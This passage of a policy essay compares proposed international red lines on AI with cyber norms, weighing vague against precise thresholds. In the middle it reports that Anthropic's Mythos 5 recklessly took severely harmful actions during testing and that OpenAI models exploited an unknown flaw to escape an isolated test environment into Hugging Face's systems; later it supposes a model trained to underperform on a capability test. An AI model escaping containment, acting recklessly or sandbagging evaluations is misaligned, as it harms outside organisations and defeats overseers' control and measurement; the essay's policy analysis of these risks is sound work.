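Anthropic describes the problem as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Recklessness fits Mythos 5 better than intention does, because the model seems to have pursued its task with little regard for whether the harm was real, and there was no sign that it pursued harm for its own sake.

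Still, a red line should not depend on a model's state of mind. The developer holds most of the evidence, and in this case it changed its interpretation within weeks. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is now investigating, but few governments could wait for such an inquiry before deciding whether to object. A model also doesn't have a reputation to protect in the way that a government does.

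It makes more sense to ask what the people running the test should have checked. Anthropic acknowledged that validating the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped, and a "should know" standard could reasonably cover both. That standard would also avoid rewarding ignorance, whereas a rule that required knowledge would leave a developer less exposed to blame if it never looked for problems. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach had noticed nothing.

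The standard also becomes stricter as developers learn more. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. A company that has published those figures could hardly call a repeat of the incident unforeseeable.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month is less clear. Its models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test environment, so whether it should have known this could happen depends on how much isolation one can expect against an unknown flaw.

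### Where the comparison with cyber norms fails

A government gives up little by promising not to break an internet that it depends on, but a promise not to build self-improving AI would mean giving up something it may hope to have before its rivals. The participants in the London meeting expected governments and companies to use national security to evade limits of this kind. In that respect, the red lines on AI development look more like the rule on disclosing software flaws by default, which the UN experts left out, than like the public core norm.

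Supporters answer that every government would lose if an AI system escaped human control, so restraint is in each one's own interest. This would make uncontrolled AI comparable to a broken internet. The argument is a good one for governments that believe the danger is real, but belief varies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 specialists about AI that automates AI research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A professor from China reported that people there tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. The sample was small and not random, so it cannot show what the Chinese government thinks, but it suggests that the common interest is less obvious than it was for the internet.

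A government that accepted such a limit would also want to verify that its rivals were complying. Governments never required the public core norm to be verifiable.

A government can comply with the public core norm mainly by restraining its own agencies, but a red line on AI self-improvement would require it to regulate companies, because they hold most of the capability. The words "knowingly allow" would therefore matter more in the rule than "conduct". This could help, because the EU has found it easier to write security duties for companies into law than restraints on spies. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 developers signed the Seoul commitments, and companies have since published capability thresholds that would trigger measures such as pausing deployment. Legislators could start from those texts. But governments may see their leading AI companies as strategic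 assets and be more reluctant to regulate them than firms that sell insecure cameras.

Thresholds are also likely to go out of date faster. Some early proposals would have limited the computation used to train a model. One, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have prohibited training with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The EU now presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but allows developers to build it. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations, four times the proposed limit.

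Limits on computation also weaken as methods become more efficient. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could reach an ability that once took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations with about 9 × 10²³, less than 4 per cent of the limit. The public core norm has avoided this problem so far, partly because the internet's basic functions change slowly and partly because the norm's threshold contains no number.

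The Dutch could place the internet's core under norm 13(f), but some AI red lines don't fit under any existing norm. None of the 11 UN norms concerns what a state may develop, so the lines on replication and self-improvement would need a new agreement. The existing norms cover more of the cyberattack line. Norm 13(f) already applies to a state that damages critical infrastructure, whether or not it uses AI. Under norm 13(i), states should try to prevent the spread of malicious digital tools, which might cover releasing an AI agent built for attacks. It would be harder to apply this norm to a general-purpose model that can also fix software.

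AI red lines on weapons of mass destruction fit most obviously into existing treaties. Several participants in London wanted to apply the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI instead of negotiating new ones. According to the campaign's website, the organisation overseeing the chemical weapons ban began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. Relying on existing treaties would leave out loss of control, which has no treaty of its own.

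### Is a vague red line better than a precise one that states refuse?

One argument for vague wording is that governments are more likely to sign it, since they rarely give up options when they can see exactly what they are losing. Once they have signed, the shared wording gives them something to argue from later. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace expected states to define norms more precisely by putting them into practice, for example by citing them when they blame someone for an attack. The *Global Call* also relies on later talks to make its red lines more precise.

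AI presents a further reason for caution, which the interviewees called the specification problem. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself, one of them said. Suppose a treaty banned any model that scored at least 80 per cent on a test of research ability. A developer could stop at 79 or train a model to do badly on the test, while a model that failed it might be dangerous for some other reason. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

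A precise red line can also be wrong from the start. OpenAI was nervous about releasing its 2019 language model, GPT-2, but the CeSIA agenda concedes that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. A treaty that drew the line there would have quickly lost credibility.

Those who prefer precision reply that a vague line lets each signatory decide whether it has complied. *AI Red Lines* makes this complaint about the companies' own thresholds, which the companies can reinterpret to allow the next model. The cyber record also supports their argument, because governments made little use of the public core principle after the KA-SAT attack, and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace could only protest when Russia reused the commission's phrase.

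A vague norm also takes many years of incidents and arguments to acquire meaning. That may be acceptable when the incidents are cut cables, which operators can repair. But if an AI system escaped control, there might not be another chance to apply the lesson.

A precise red line may still be useful even if governments reject it, because critics can judge conduct against it. But governments may never negotiate over it, just as they never negotiated Microsoft's proposed treaty.

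Some drafters want to separate the prohibition from its numerical thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, but describes many of its thresholds as guesses that might belong outside the agreement. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its agenda, CeSIA also favours legal texts with technical definitions that experts can update.

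This is better than either extreme if the treaty itself creates a body to do the updating. The Paris Call had no such body. The experts in the survey rejected thresholds set by companies alone and, less strongly, by governments alone. They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and the people affected, which is similar to how the GCSC worked. Governments that refuse to accept a precise line now may also refuse to let such a panel write one later.

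A precise red line does not always need a number, either. On a scale from −2 to 2, the same experts rated being verifiable by outsiders at 1.56 and being at least partly quantitative at only 0.62. A general can understand "No AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" without a numerical threshold. For lines like this, governments may as well sign the short version now and negotiate the details later. Self-improvement is different because a line on it depends almost entirely on how much is allowed. If the line were vague, a government could sign it without changing anything, and each developer would decide for itself when it had gone too far.
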